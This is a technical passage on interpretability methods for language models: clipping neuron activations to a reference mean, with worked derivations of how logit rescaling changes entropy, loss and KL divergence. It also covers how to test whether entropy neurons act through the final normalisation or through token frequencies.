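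The reference text also has to be long enough. Miller and colleagues tested a proposed circuit for the name task by mean-ablating everything outside it, and its score rose steadily as they added reference prompts. That experiment replaced many components at once, so small errors could add up, but a neuron that rarely fires can have a poorly estimated mean on its own. If it fires at a fixed height on a fraction p of n independent tokens and is otherwise at 0, the relative standard error of its mean is

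√((1 − p) / (pn))

For p = 1%, this is about 31% with 1,000 tokens and 6% with 25,600. Tokens from the same passage are not independent, so real errors are usually larger.

Computing μ on separate text prevents the tested activations from influencing their own threshold. With ten tokens, a single activation of 9 contributes 0.9 to the mean. With hundreds of thousands of tokens, using the same text for both is harmless. For example, the confidence-neuron test in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* took its means from the same 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens that it tested on.

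### The first token

The first token of a sequence behaves differently from the rest. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that in GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's residual-stream vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. First-token vectors are typically almost ten times as long as vectors at other positions. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, also found irregular growth at the first position and left that position out of their averages. The first token cannot attend to any other token, so if every sequence opens with the same marker, the model computes the same values at that position every time.

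The MLP block reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, so a long vector does not by itself produce a large activation. But the vector may also point in an unusual direction, which can produce an extreme activation, and even one of these per sequence can distort μ. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 50 at the first token and averages 1 elsewhere. Including the first token raises the mean to 1.19 in 256-token sequences, 1.49 in 100-token sequences and 5.08 in 12-token prompts. With the 12-token mean, clipping would leave all ordinary activations between 1 and 5 unchanged.

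The first token can distort the test results too. If every sequence opens with the same marker, the first token adds the same measurement each time. If its vector is still ten times the usual length at the final normalisation, a given change in activation has only about a tenth of the usual effect on the normalised vector. For neurons in earlier layers, a change at the first token may also spread widely, because 55.3% of attention heads in GPT-2 Medium direct at least 30% of their attention to it.

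A sensible default is to exclude the first token from both the mean and the test, and to report the exclusion. The same applies to end-of-text markers inside a sequence, which also have unusually variable residual streams in GPT-2 models. An experimenter can also exclude these positions from only the mean or only the test. Similarly, when *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* trained models to keep the spread of the residual stream consistent, it left these positions out of the target average but still applied the training penalty to them.

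Software can change which token comes first. Stolfo and colleagues used TransformerLens, a library for inspecting and altering a model's internal values. It adds an opening marker by default, even for models trained without one. This is because attention heads tend to use position 0 as a resting state, according to the notes in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*. The notes recommend turning this off for fragments of text. Otherwise, building a repeated passage from two separately tokenised copies would put a second marker in the middle.

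### One mean per position

When all prompts follow a template, the experimenter can compute a separate mean μₜ for each position t and replace aₜ by min(aₜ, μₜ). Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) used per-position means in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, but with full mean-ablation. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, and looked for neurons that contribute to the answer in all three formats. To test a candidate set, they replaced the other neurons in the later layers with their means and measured how much of the correct answer's score remained.

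Each neuron's reference mean at a given position was its average activation there over a large set of number pairs not used for evaluation. The prompts differ in length, so positions were counted backwards from the final token, where the model produces its answer. This way, each replacement value came from comparable positions in other prompts.

Suppose a neuron's average activation is 0 at the first three positions of a four-token template and 8 at the last. On one prompt, it reaches 10 at the last position. The mean over all positions is 2, so clipping to it would remove 8 units, most of which the neuron produces whatever numbers are in the prompt. Clipping to the last position's own mean of 8 removes only the 2 units specific to this prompt. The overall mean is better for measuring what the neuron contributes at the answer position, and the per-position mean is better for measuring the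 effect of its response to these particular numbers.

Per-position means are less useful for ordinary text, where a given position, such as 57, has no consistent role. They are also noisier, because splitting 25,600 tokens across 256 positions leaves 100 values for each mean. If the tokens are independent and equally variable, each mean's standard error is 16 times that of a single overall mean. When prompts differ in length, counting positions from the end averages the first token of a short prompt with middle tokens of longer ones. The simplest fix is to drop first tokens before averaging.

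### The procedure

The reference mean must use activations measured after the nonlinearity, because those values multiply the neuron's output weights. In models with gated MLP blocks, such as Llama, the activation is the product of the gate's output, after its nonlinearity, and the linear projection. Averaging before the nonlinearity gives a different baseline. For example, a GeLU maps inputs of −3 and 3 to about 0 and 3, so the mean output is about 1.5. The mean input is 0, which the GeLU maps to 0.

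```
# Part 1: compute the reference mean on separate text
values = []
for text in reference_texts:
    a = the neuron's activations after the nonlinearity
    add a[t] to values for every t, except position 0
        and end-of-text markers
mu = average(values)

# Part 2: clip and compare
for text in test_texts:
    logits_before, a = run(model, text)
    P = positions to clip, without position 0
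    logits_after = run(model, text,
                       replacing a[t] by min(a[t], mu) for t in P)

    for t in positions to measure:
        store a[t] and the decrease: max(a[t] - mu, 0) if t in P, else 0
        for logits in (logits_before[t], logits_after[t]):
            p = softmax(logits)
            store entropy   = -sum(p * log(p))
            store loss      = -log(p[token at t+1]), if there is one
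            store top token = the token with the largest p
```

The logits at position t predict the token at t + 1, so pairing them with the token at t would give meaningless losses. TransformerLens can return the logits, the loss or both. The experimenter needs the logits, since the loss alone does not determine the entropy or the top token. It is best to store per-token values and average them later.

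For a final-layer neuron, the positions to measure can be the same as those to clip. For an earlier neuron, they should include later tokens, because attention may carry the effect there. The choice of positions to ablate can also affect the conclusion. In the name task, Miller and colleagues got consistently lower scores when they ablated at every position rather than only those outside the proposed circuit. No two of the seven earlier studies they surveyed used exactly the same method, and they urge researchers to describe their procedure precisely.

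### Checks on the run

The first check is to set the threshold above the neuron's maximum activation. The model's predictions should then be the same with and without the ablation, apart from rounding error. A difference usually means that the two runs used different settings, such as numerical precision or an opening marker, or that the code overwrites activations it shouldn't.

Setting the threshold below the neuron's minimum activation tests the other extreme. Every activation then becomes μ, so the results must match those of an ablation that fixes the neuron at μ.

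Both checks can miss code that clips the wrong neuron. For a final-layer neuron with output weights w, we can subtract max(a − μ, 0) · w from the saved residual stream x ourselves, then apply the final normalisation and unembedding. The resulting predictions must match those of the second run. Both w and x must come from the same version of the model, because TransformerLens can shift them by constants that do not affect the predictions.

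The results should include the reference text, the value of μ, the share of tokens clipped, and the average decrease in activation over all measured tokens and over clipped tokens alone. These figures help to interpret a small effect. If clipping a final-layer neuron lowers average entropy by 0.01, the average drop at the clipped tokens is 0.5 when 2% of tokens are clipped, but only 0.02 when half are. When the share clipped is close to zero, a null result is uninformative because the test has hardly changed the neuron's activation.

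## What changes in entropy and loss show

For each measured token, a clipping run gives the entropy, the loss and the top token with and without the neuron's above-average activation. These results are easiest to interpret when clipping multiplies all the logits by the same factor β. This can happen when the neuron affects the scale of the final normalisation. We can then calculate how entropy and loss will change without knowing the neuron's role.

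### Multiplying all logits by β

Write z for the logits of the intact model at one position. After multiplication by β, the probability of token v is

pᵥ = exp(βzᵥ) / Z(β), where Z(β) = Σᵥ exp(βzᵥ)

β is the inverse of the temperature, so a larger β sharpens the distribution and a smaller one flattens it. The intact model has β = 1.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, derive the effect of β on loss and entropy from Z(β). The loss is

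L = log Z(β) − β · z(correct token)

The derivative of log Z(β) is Σᵥ zᵥ exp(βzᵥ) / Z(β), which is the mean logit E(z) under the model's probabilities. Therefore

dL/dβ = E(z) − z(correct token)

Sharpening lowers the loss if the correct token's logit is above this mean and raises it if the logit is below.

Entropy is the average of the loss over all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

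H = log Z(β) − βE(z)

When we differentiate this, the two terms in E(z) cancel and leave −β · dE(z)/dβ. Each probability pᵥ changes at the rate pᵥ(zᵥ − E(z)), so E(z) changes at the rate Σᵥ zᵥpᵥ(zᵥ − E(z)), which is the variance of the logits. Therefore

dH/dβ = −β Var(z)

Sharpening never raises the entropy, because a variance is never negative. Entropy changes most where the logits vary a lot under the model's probabilities, and hardly at all where one token already has nearly all the probability.

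### An example with three logits

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, and clipping a neuron raises β from 1 to 1.25.

| Correct token | Logit | Probability before | Probability after | Loss before | Loss after | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | 0.731 | 0.408 | 0.314 | −0.094 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | 0.209 | 1.408 | 1.564 | +0.156 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | 0.060 | 2.408 | 2.814 | +0.406 |

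Entropy falls by 0.107, from 0.832 to 0.725, whichever token comes next. The derivative at β = 1 gives a good estimate of this fall. The variance of the logits there is 0.424, so increasing β by 0.25 should lower entropy by about 0.106.

The change in loss depends on the correct token. If the three tokens really do come next with the probabilities the intact model gives them, the average change is

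0.665 × (−0.094) + 0.245 × 0.156 + 0.090 × 0.406 = +0.012

This average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the intact distribution p to the clipped distribution q:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵥ pᵥ log(pᵥ / qᵥ)

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

### The limits of the hedging pattern

Stolfo and colleagues found that clipping the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small or LLaMA2 7B lowers the loss on correct predictions and raises it on wrong ones. They describe the neuron's role in GPT-2 Small as hedging, since it slightly raises the loss when the model is right but helps avoid large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

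The three-logit example produces the same pattern, although it contains no neuron and no mechanism for detecting errors. Any intervention that multiplies the logits by more than 1, such as lowering the temperature, will produce it too. The pattern is good evidence that clipping sharpens the output but does not show that the neuron is dedicated to hedging.

Dividing the tokens into "correct" and "wrong" is also only an approximate guide to where sharpening raises the loss. The derivative of the loss L with respect to β is (L − H)/β, where H is the entropy, so a small amount of sharpening raises the loss exactly where the loss exceeds the entropy. The loss never exceeds the entropy when the top token is correct, so sharpening cannot raise it there, but sharpening can also lower the loss when the top token is wrong. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.40, a second token 0.35,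 and 25 others 0.01 each. If the second token comes next, the top token was wrong, but β = 1.25 raises the second token's probability to 0.40 and lowers the loss from 1.05 to 0.91.

The per-token changes would look the same whether a neuron raised entropy in the right places or in the wrong ones. The next table applies the changes from the three-logit example to two texts, one where the next tokens occur at the rates the intact model predicts and one where they occur at the rates the clipped model predicts.

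| Actual rates of A, B and C | Change in average loss after clipping | Loss minus entropy, intact | Loss minus entropy, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | +0.012 | 0 | +0.119 |
| 0.731, 0.209, 0.060 | −0.012 | −0.095 | 0 |

In the first text, the neuron's firing keeps the model from being overconfident. In the second, it makes the model underconfident, so clipping is an improvement. Average loss minus average entropy distinguishes the two cases: it is positive when the model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. An experimenter who wants to argue that a neuron hedges should compute this difference at the clipped tokens, with and without clipping.

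A neuron that corrects overconfidence may flatten every prediction by the same factor, in which case a fixed change to the model's weights could replace it. To test for this, we can fit a single multiplier β to the clipped model's logits on separate text, choosing the value that gives the lowest average loss, and do the same for the intact model. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the average loss is a convex function of β, with a unique minimum as long as the model gets at least one prediction wrong. If clipping had multiplied all logits by 1.25, the best β for the clipped model would be 0.8 times the best β for the intact model, and the refitted models would have the same loss. If the refitted clipped model still has the higher loss, the neuron had an effect that a uniform change in confidence cannot replace, such as flattening some predictions more than others.

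### Why a rise in average loss says little

The KL result applies beyond rescaling. If p gives the true rates at which tokens come next, replacing it with any other distribution q raises the average loss by KL(p‖q). For a calibrated model, any change to the output distribution therefore raises the average loss, whether it sharpens the distribution, flattens it or moves probability between unrelated tokens. Ablating any one of the three confidence neurons in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* increased the loss, but ablating a neuron with a quite different function could do the same.

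A fall in average loss is more informative, because it means that the intact model's probabilities were wrong in a way that the ablation partly corrected. This counts as miscalibration only under a fairly strict definition, because the loss can fall even when the model looks perfectly calibrated overall. For example, when a model gives its top token a probability of 0.7, it may be right 70% of the time overall, but 80% of the time on one kind of text and 60% on another. An ablation that sharpens only the predictions on the first kind can lower the loss.

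Real models are not perfectly calibrated either. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) call a model entropy calibrated if the average entropy of its predictions, as it generates text, equals its average loss on human text. They tested four families of models with up to about 70 billion parameters on Wikipedia passages, stories and programming problems. The base models, which have had no instruction tuning, had entropy well above their loss, and the gap grew as the generated text got longer. On Wikipedia passages and stories, larger models were about as badly calibrated as smaller ones, so size alone is no reason to assume that a model is calibrated.

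Their measure differs from the gap in the table above, where both entropy and loss come from the same fixed text. Cao and colleagues attribute the rising entropy mainly to small errors that accumulate as the model reads its own earlier output. Generated text also complicates ablation experiments, because two runs that generate freely soon contain different words, and a difference in entropy may come from the text and not directly from the neuron.

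Mattei and Loureiro give an example in which sharpening each prediction makes whole sequences less predictable. A toy model writes two binary tokens. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is 1 with probability 0.51, and after a 0 it is 0 with probability 0.99. Raising β sharpens each prediction, but it also makes the first token more likely to be 1, and the token after a 1 is harder to predict. The entropy of the whole sequence falls from 1.074 at β = 1 to 1.058 at β = 3, then rises to 1.077 at β = 10. The rule that sharpening lowers entropy holds for one prediction with a fixed context, so the intact and clipped models should be run on the same text.

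### Plotting the change in loss against the initial loss

A common way to display per-token results is to put the initial loss L₀ on the horizontal axis and the change L₁ − L₀ on the vertical axis, where L₁ is the loss after clipping. Both axes contain L₀, which builds in a relation between them. For a rescaling by β, the relation is exact:

L₁ − L₀ = (β − 1)(L₀ − H₀) + KL(p‖q)

Here H₀ is the initial entropy. For tokens with the same initial distribution and the same β, the points lie on a straight line with slope β − 1. In the three-logit example, the slope is 0.25, and the line crosses zero at a loss of about 0.78, slightly below the entropy of 0.832. An upward slope therefore adds little to the observation that entropy fell. Flattening produces a downward slope. Stolfo and colleagues observed a downward trend on repeated passages in Pythia 410M, where clipping a token frequency neuron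 raised the entropy.

A downward slope can also come from regression to the mean. Suppose an ablation disturbs the losses without a systematic pattern, so that L₀ and L₁ have the same variance and a correlation of r. The slope of the change against L₀ is then r − 1, which is negative unless r = 1. Loss tends to fall on tokens where it was unusually high and rise on tokens where it was unusually low, even though the ablation had no specific effect on either group.

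Plotting the change against the initial entropy avoids the shared term, since entropy does not depend on which token came next. We can also compare each change with what rescaling alone would produce. For each token, we find the β for which the intact model's logits, multiplied by β, give the same entropy as the clipped model's prediction. Entropy falls steadily as β rises, so a simple numerical search finds this value. We then subtract the loss change that this β predicts from the observed loss change. The remainder is the part that sharpening or flattening does not explain. If it is close to zero at every token, the scatter plot contains no information beyond the entropy changes and the initial predictions.

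### Signed and absolute averages

The signed average of the changes in loss measures the net increase in loss from clipping. The absolute average, which drops the sign at each token before averaging, measures how much the loss changes in either direction. In the three-logit example, if each token comes next at its predicted rate, the signed average is 0.012 and the absolute average is 0.137, about 11 times as large.

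The ratio between the absolute and signed averages also depends on the strength of the intervention. When β is 1.125 instead of 1.25, the absolute average falls to about half, 0.070, and the signed average to about a quarter, 0.003. For a calibrated model, the net increase in loss from a small disturbance grows with the square of its size, because the increases and decreases at individual tokens cancel to first order. A weak neuron can therefore have a clear absolute effect but almost no measurable signed effect.

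An absolute average, such as the one Stolfo and colleagues use, measures how strongly a neuron influences the output, but not whether the neuron helps. Any disturbance, including rounding errors, makes this average positive, so it needs to be compared with the averages for other neurons. Taking the absolute value after averaging instead gives the size of the net effect, in which opposite changes have cancelled.

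Entropy change can also be signed or absolute. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) takes the absolute difference at each token and averages over tokens, so both increases and decreases in the model's confidence raise the score. For a neuron that may regulate confidence, the direction of the change is the main result, so the signed change should come first.

Papers also differ in what a positive sign means. *INTRYGUE* (2026), which studies how to estimate a model's uncertainty when it answers from retrieved documents, compares ablating 30 entropy neurons with ablating random neurons from the same layer. Ablating the entropy neurons consistently lowered entropy, while ablating the random neurons had almost no effect. The paper plots the change in entropy as before minus after, so a positive value means entropy fell. In the same figure, it plots changes in neuron activations as after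 minus before, so a positive value means activation rose.

### Per-token and pooled results

Because of this cancellation, the change in loss should be reported for separate groups of tokens as well as for all tokens pooled. A simple first split is by whether the intact model's top token was correct. Grouping tokens by initial entropy also shows whether the effect is concentrated on confident predictions. Sharpening affects a wrong prediction made with an entropy of 0.1 very differently from one made with an entropy of 5.

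Outliers can also distort pooled losses, because a loss can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* gives an extreme example from a version of GPT-2 XL retrained to work without its normalisation layers. On the Pile, a large collection of text, the retrained model's mean loss was 130.2 and the original's was 2.4, but their medians were 1.09 and 1.01. Three text samples caused almost all of the difference in means. They contained characters or character sequences absent from the retraining text, and the loss on some of their tokens was in the hundreds of thousands or higher. The retrained model's mean loss was 2.40 on a filtered version of the Pile without such characters.

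Clipping one neuron is unlikely to cause anything so dramatic. But a neuron that limits confidence would have its largest effects on rare, confidently wrong predictions, so removing outliers would remove the effect under study. It is better to keep the outliers, report the median and extreme percentiles alongside the mean, and check how much of the mean comes from the few largest changes.

An average of per-token percentage changes in entropy can be large even if the predictions barely change. Suppose clipping lowers the entropy from 0.02 to 0.01 at one token and from 4.0 to 3.9 at another. The average of the two percentage reductions is 26%, but the total entropy falls by less than 3%. This can happen on repeated text, where entropy is often close to zero. Dividing the change in average entropy by the initial average entropy avoids the problem, and reporting the change in nats (the unit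 of entropy with natural logarithms) makes results on different texts easier to compare.

Experimenters should also compute the entropy at each position and then average the entropies, rather than average the probability distributions first. As Mattei and Loureiro point out, sharpening every individual prediction does not necessarily sharpen the average distribution.

### What to report beside entropy

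Entropy does not measure whether a prediction is right. Swapping the probabilities of tokens A and C in the three-logit example leaves entropy at 0.832, but makes C the top token and raises the loss on A from 0.408 to 2.408. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowers entropy but raises the loss on human text. They also found that it leaves the largest models with too little entropy.

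A fall in entropy doesn't even establish that clipping rescaled the logits. For any small change Δz in the logits, the change in entropy is approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz)

where the covariance is taken under the model's probabilities. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives this formula step by step for reinforcement learning, where it helps to explain why models lose entropy during training. Entropy falls whenever the change favours tokens that were already likely. Rescaling is the special case in which Δz is proportional to z, and the formula then reduces to the variance result above.

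In the three-logit example, adding 0.356 to the highest logit alone lowers the entropy as much as multiplying all the logits by 1.25.

| | All logits × 1.25 | Highest logit + 0.356 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy after the change | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Change in loss if A is correct | −0.094 | −0.106 |
| Change in loss if B is correct | +0.156 | +0.250 |
| Change in loss if C is correct | +0.406 | +0.250 |
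| Top token | A, unchanged | A, unchanged |
| KL(intact‖changed) | 0.0124 | 0.0135 |

Rescaling makes B more likely relative to C, while raising only A's logit leaves their ratio unchanged. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) gives a method that can show this difference. It divides the tokens into two groups and splits the entropy change exactly into a part from probability moving between the groups and a part from changes within each group. If one group is the top token and the other is everything else, the within-group part is zero when only the top logit is raised, but not when the logits are rescaled.

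**Change of top token.** This measure is the share of positions where clipping changes the model's most likely next token. Rescaling the logits never changes the top token, so frequent changes rule out pure rescaling. An absence of changes is much weaker evidence for rescaling, as the table shows. Mattei and Loureiro prove that rescaling is the only linear operation on the logits that preserves the top token for every possible input, apart from adding the same number to all the logits. An experiment that finds no changes can't establish rescaling from this result, because a neuron's effect need not be linear in the logits and the experiment covers only some inputs.

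The KL divergence KL(p‖q) measures how far the prediction after an intervention, q, diverges from the original prediction, p. It is sensitive to changes anywhere in the distribution, including those that leave both the entropy and the top token the same. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) averages this divergence over contexts and divides the result by a measure of the intervention's effect size. This makes strong and weak interventions easier to compare, but strength still affects the result, because for small changes the divergence grows with the square of the effect.

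KL divergence is not symmetric, so the report should state its direction. KL(p‖q), with the intact model first, equals the expected rise in loss for a calibrated model. The reverse direction, KL(q‖p), can be used to test for rescaling. Mattei and Loureiro show that, among all distributions with a given entropy, the rescaled version of p has the smallest KL(q‖p) if p has a single most likely token. In the three-logit example, this minimum is 0.0115 for an entropy of 0.725, and raising only the top logit gives 0.0129. An experimenter can compute the minimum for the entropy that clipping produced and compare it with the observed divergence. If the observed divergence is much larger, clipping did more than change the model's confidence.

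The loss can also improve while the model's predictions move far from the original ones, so measuring only the loss can miss a large divergence. Zeng and colleagues replaced some of a Llama model's activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses activations as combinations of a few features. This lowered the average loss by 0.20, but the divergence from the original model was 495, compared with 109 for a standard autoencoder that raised the loss by 0.10. These divergences are probably totals over many tokens, so only their relative size is informative. When the researchers trained the autoencoder to stay closer to the original predictions, the divergence fell to 98 and the improvement in loss disappeared.

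The usual measure of calibration error groups predictions by the probability of the top token and averages the absolute difference between that probability and the share of correct predictions. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removing the normalisation layers from GPT-2 Medium lowered the average entropy from 2.86 to 2.53 and raised the calibration error from 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints 0.0019 for the first calibration error, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.) The fall in entropy alone could not establish that the model became overconfident, but the two results together support that conclusion.

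This error has no sign, so it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Loss minus entropy has a sign, but it can be zero when overconfidence on some tokens cancels underconfidence on others. Reporting both measures, for all tokens and separately for the clipped tokens, makes up for what each one misses.

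## Finding the route from the neuron to the output

In the three-logit example, raising only the top logit lowered entropy as much as rescaling all the logits did, but the resulting probabilities differed. Two mechanisms can also produce identical probabilities. Suppose tokens A, B and C again have logits 2, 1 and 0. Suppose also that A is the rarest in ordinary text and C the most common, with log frequencies spaced one unit apart. Clipping a neuron might multiply all three logits by 1.25, or it might remove a push towards common tokens, raising A's logit by 0.25 and lowering C's by 0.25.

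| | Clipping rescales the logits | Clipping removes a push towards common tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logits after clipping | 2.5, 1.25, 0 | 2.25, 1, −0.25 |
| Probabilities after clipping | 0.731, 0.209, 0.060 | 0.731, 0.209, 0.060 |
| Same, with the normalisation scale held fixed | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.731, 0.209, 0.060 |
| Same, with the frequency direction held fixed | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |

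The clipped logits in the two columns differ by a constant 0.25, which doesn't change the softmax output, so no measurement of the output at this token can distinguish the two mechanisms. Their effects would diverge over many tokens, because rescaling exaggerates whatever the model predicts at each position, while the frequency push favours the same common tokens everywhere. A more direct test, shown in the last two rows, is to clip the neuron while blocking one route and measure how much of the effect remains.

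### Through the final normalisation

The final normalisation subtracts the residual stream's mean, then divides by its standard deviation, which is proportional to the length of the mean-subtracted stream. A neuron can therefore shrink the logits by making the stream longer. To do so without favouring particular tokens, it has to write in a direction that the unembedding maps to nearly zero.

Suppose the residual stream has length 10 without the neuron, and the neuron adds a vector of length 7.5 at right angles to it, in an ignored direction. The total length is then √(10² + 7.5²) = 12.5. After the neuron's vector is removed, the model divides by 10 instead of 12.5, so every logit grows by a factor of 1.25. Entropy falls, and the loss falls or rises depending on the next token.

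Clipping removes only part of that vector. If the neuron's output weights w have length 1.5, its activation is 5 and its mean is 1, clipping shortens its vector from 7.5 to 1.5. The stream's length drops to 10.11 and the logits grow by a factor of 1.24. For a stream of length S without the neuron, and w at right angles to it, the multiplier is

β = √((S² + a²‖w‖²) / (S² + μ²‖w‖²))

Because the squares of the lengths add, a small contribution barely lengthens the residual stream. Adding 1 unit to a stream of length 10 lengthens it by 0.5%, while adding 7.5 units lengthens it by 25%. This helps explain why GPT-2's entropy neurons have such large output weights.

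Whether the neuron makes the model more or less confident depends on what else is in the residual stream. If other components have already written 7.5 units in exactly the opposite direction, the neuron's output cancels theirs, the stream shrinks from 12.5 to 10, and the model becomes more confident. That may be why Gurnee and colleagues found one neuron that raised entropy and another, with nearly opposite output weights, that lowered it. Because a neuron's weights alone don't determine the sign of its effect, an experimenter has to measure how w lines up with the residual stream on real text.

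In GPT-2, the rescaling can also occasionally change the top token, even if the neuron writes nothing that the unembedding reads. This happens because LayerNorm adds its learned shift after the division. The shift contributes a fixed amount to each logit, and only the rest of the logit grows or shrinks. RMSNorm has no such shift.

### Finding candidates in the weights

Two measures computed from the weights alone pick out neurons that might work this way. The first, LogitVar, asks how unevenly a neuron's output affects the vocabulary. Write Wₜ for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token t. Then

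LogitVar(w) = Varₜ( Wₜ · w / (‖Wₜ‖ ‖w‖) )

LogitVar is the variance, over all tokens, of the cosine between the neuron's output weights, w, and each token's unembedding vector. If the neuron pushes every logit by nearly the same amount, the variance is close to zero and the softmax cancels the push. LogitVar ignores the length of w, so a neuron with tiny weights can score as low as an entropy neuron. It also ignores the lengths of the unembedding vectors, and when these differ, equal cosines change the logits by unequal amounts. A low LogitVar is more convincing if the cosines themselves are near zero.

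The second measure looks for the directions that the unembedding ignores. The singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ describes W as a set of perpendicular directions in the residual stream (the columns of V), each with a singular value that gives how strongly W amplifies it. In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues found that the singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around number 755 of 768. The remaining dozen or so directions form an effective null space, where writing changes the logits very little. They were surprised to find one, because the unembedding maps 768 numbers to 50,257 and has no obvious reason to waste any of the 768. If V₀ contains the k directions with the smallest singular values, the null-space share of a neuron is

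ρ = ‖V₀ᵀw‖ / ‖w‖

The value of k was set to 12 for GPT-2 Small and to 40, about 1% of the dimensions, for LLaMA2 7B. A random direction would have a ρ of roughly √(k/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. That is about 0.13 in GPT-2 Small and 0.10 in LLaMA2 7B. The entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small write almost exclusively into the null space.

Because ρ is a ratio of lengths, a neuron with a high ρ can still write a sizeable component outside the null space. If ρ = 0.9 and the neuron adds a vector of length 7.5, the component outside the null space has length 7.5 × √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 3.3. The choice of k is also somewhat arbitrary when the singular values decline without a sharp drop. Before computing either measure, the experimenter should multiply each column of W by the matching entry of the normalisation's learned scale γ, as Stolfo and colleagues do. Otherwise the null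 space is that of W alone, which the model never applies without γ.

High weight norm is a less reliable sign than the GPT-2 results suggest. In Llama-3-8B, Tighidet and colleagues found that neurons with low LogitVar and high ρ had smaller output weights than other neurons, so they dropped norm as a criterion. According to the formula for β, small output weights can still have a sizeable effect if the activations are large or the residual stream has a small norm, but a researcher has to measure that.

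### Freezing the normalisation scale

To measure how much of a neuron's effect passes through the normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues ablate the neuron twice, once normally and once while holding the normalisation's denominator at its original value. Write D(x) = √(Var(x) + ε) for that denominator, x for the intact residual stream after the last layer, and x′ = x + (μ − a)w for the stream after full mean-ablation. Let L(x, D) be the loss when the model subtracts the mean of x, divides by D and continues as usual. Then

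total effect: TE = E |L(x′, D(x′)) − L(x, D(x))|

direct effect: DE = E |L(x′, D(x)) − L(x, D(x))|

share through the normalisation: 1 − DE/TE

E averages over tokens. If a neuron writes only into the null space, freezing the denominator removes its whole effect, so DE is zero and the share is 1. If the neuron only changes a few logits and barely changes the stream's length, DE equals TE and the share is 0.

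The ratio can take odd values because both averages use absolute changes. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.03 at every token through the logits and lowers it by 0.02 through the normalisation. The total effect is 0.01, the direct effect is 0.03, and the "share" is −2. A negative value means the two routes oppose each other. When the total effect is near zero, the ratio can take almost any value below 1, so it should always appear next to TE.

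Stolfo and colleagues considered measuring the normalisation's contribution alone, by changing only the scale. They decided against it because they were looking for neurons with a small direct effect, and a neuron with a large one, such as a neuron that strongly boosts one token, can also score highly on this measure by lengthening the stream a lot.

One experiment in GPT-2 Small compared six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons from the last layer. The random neurons showed no significant difference between total and direct effect. The entropy neurons showed a substantial difference, and for some of them the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Across all the neurons in the layer, those with the highest ρ also had the largest share of their effect passing through the normalisation. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because ρ is computed from the weights alone,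 while the share is measured by intervening on the model as it processes real text.

The size of the share varies a lot between model families.

| Model | Typical share of entropy neurons' effect through the normalisation |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B, Phi-2 | about 80% |
| Pythia, Gemma 2B | about 30–40% |

In Pythia and Gemma, most of the effect of these "entropy neurons" remains when the normalisation scale cannot change. A fall in entropy after clipping such a neuron therefore does not show that the normalisation is responsible.

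Stolfo and colleagues suspect that architecture and training settings explain the variation. One candidate is dropout, which randomly zeroes values during training and so encourages redundant storage of information. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether dropout was applied to the residual stream during training. The dropout version had lower singular values in its unembedding, and the gap was largest for the ten or so smallest, which suggests a more pronounced null space. The comparison covered only the unembedding, so it does not establish that dropout produces more entropy neurons or that its absence explains the low figures for Pythia and Gemma.

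All these shares come from full mean-ablation and absolute changes in loss, averaged over 30 to 100 sequences of 256 tokens per model, and they may not hold for clipping. The direct effect on the logits grows in proportion to the change in activation, while the lengthening of the stream grows roughly with the square of the neuron's contribution if that contribution is at right angles to the rest of the stream. Clipping changes only above-average activations, where the normalisation should matter most, so the normalisation's share could well be higher than the published one, though nobody seems to have checked.

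The check is easy for a final-layer neuron. We set x′ to x + (min(a, μ) − a)w, compute the output once with D(x′) and once with D(x), and compare both with the intact model's output.

Papers also use "direct effect" in different ways. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* uses it to mean the effect of removing a component's output just before the final normalisation, when the normalisation scale can change in response. For a final-layer neuron, that corresponds to what Stolfo and colleagues call the total effect. The LayerNorm paper calls the frozen-scale calculation direct logit attribution, a common shortcut for estimating a component's contribution to the logits. For attention heads in GPT-2 Small, the shortcut's average error was 49% of the average size of the direct effect. It would miss an entropy neuron's effect almost completely, because it freezes the scale that the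 neuron changes.

### Through token frequencies

When a language model has little information about the next token, it can predict tokens according to how common they are. Stolfo and colleagues saw signs of this in Pythia 410M. Across 10,000 tokens, predictions with higher entropy tended to be closer to the token frequencies in the model's training text. A neuron could therefore change the model's confidence by moving the output towards or away from those frequencies, without using the normalisation.

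To test for this route, they hold one direction in the logits fixed. Let v be the vector of log token frequencies with its average subtracted, l the intact logits and l′ the logits after ablation. The corrected logits are

l̃ = l′ + ((l · v − l′ · v) / ‖v‖²) v

This adds just enough of v to restore the original projection on the frequency direction. The remaining change in loss is the direct effect (DE) for this test, and 1 − DE/TE is again the share of the total effect (TE) that the route explains.

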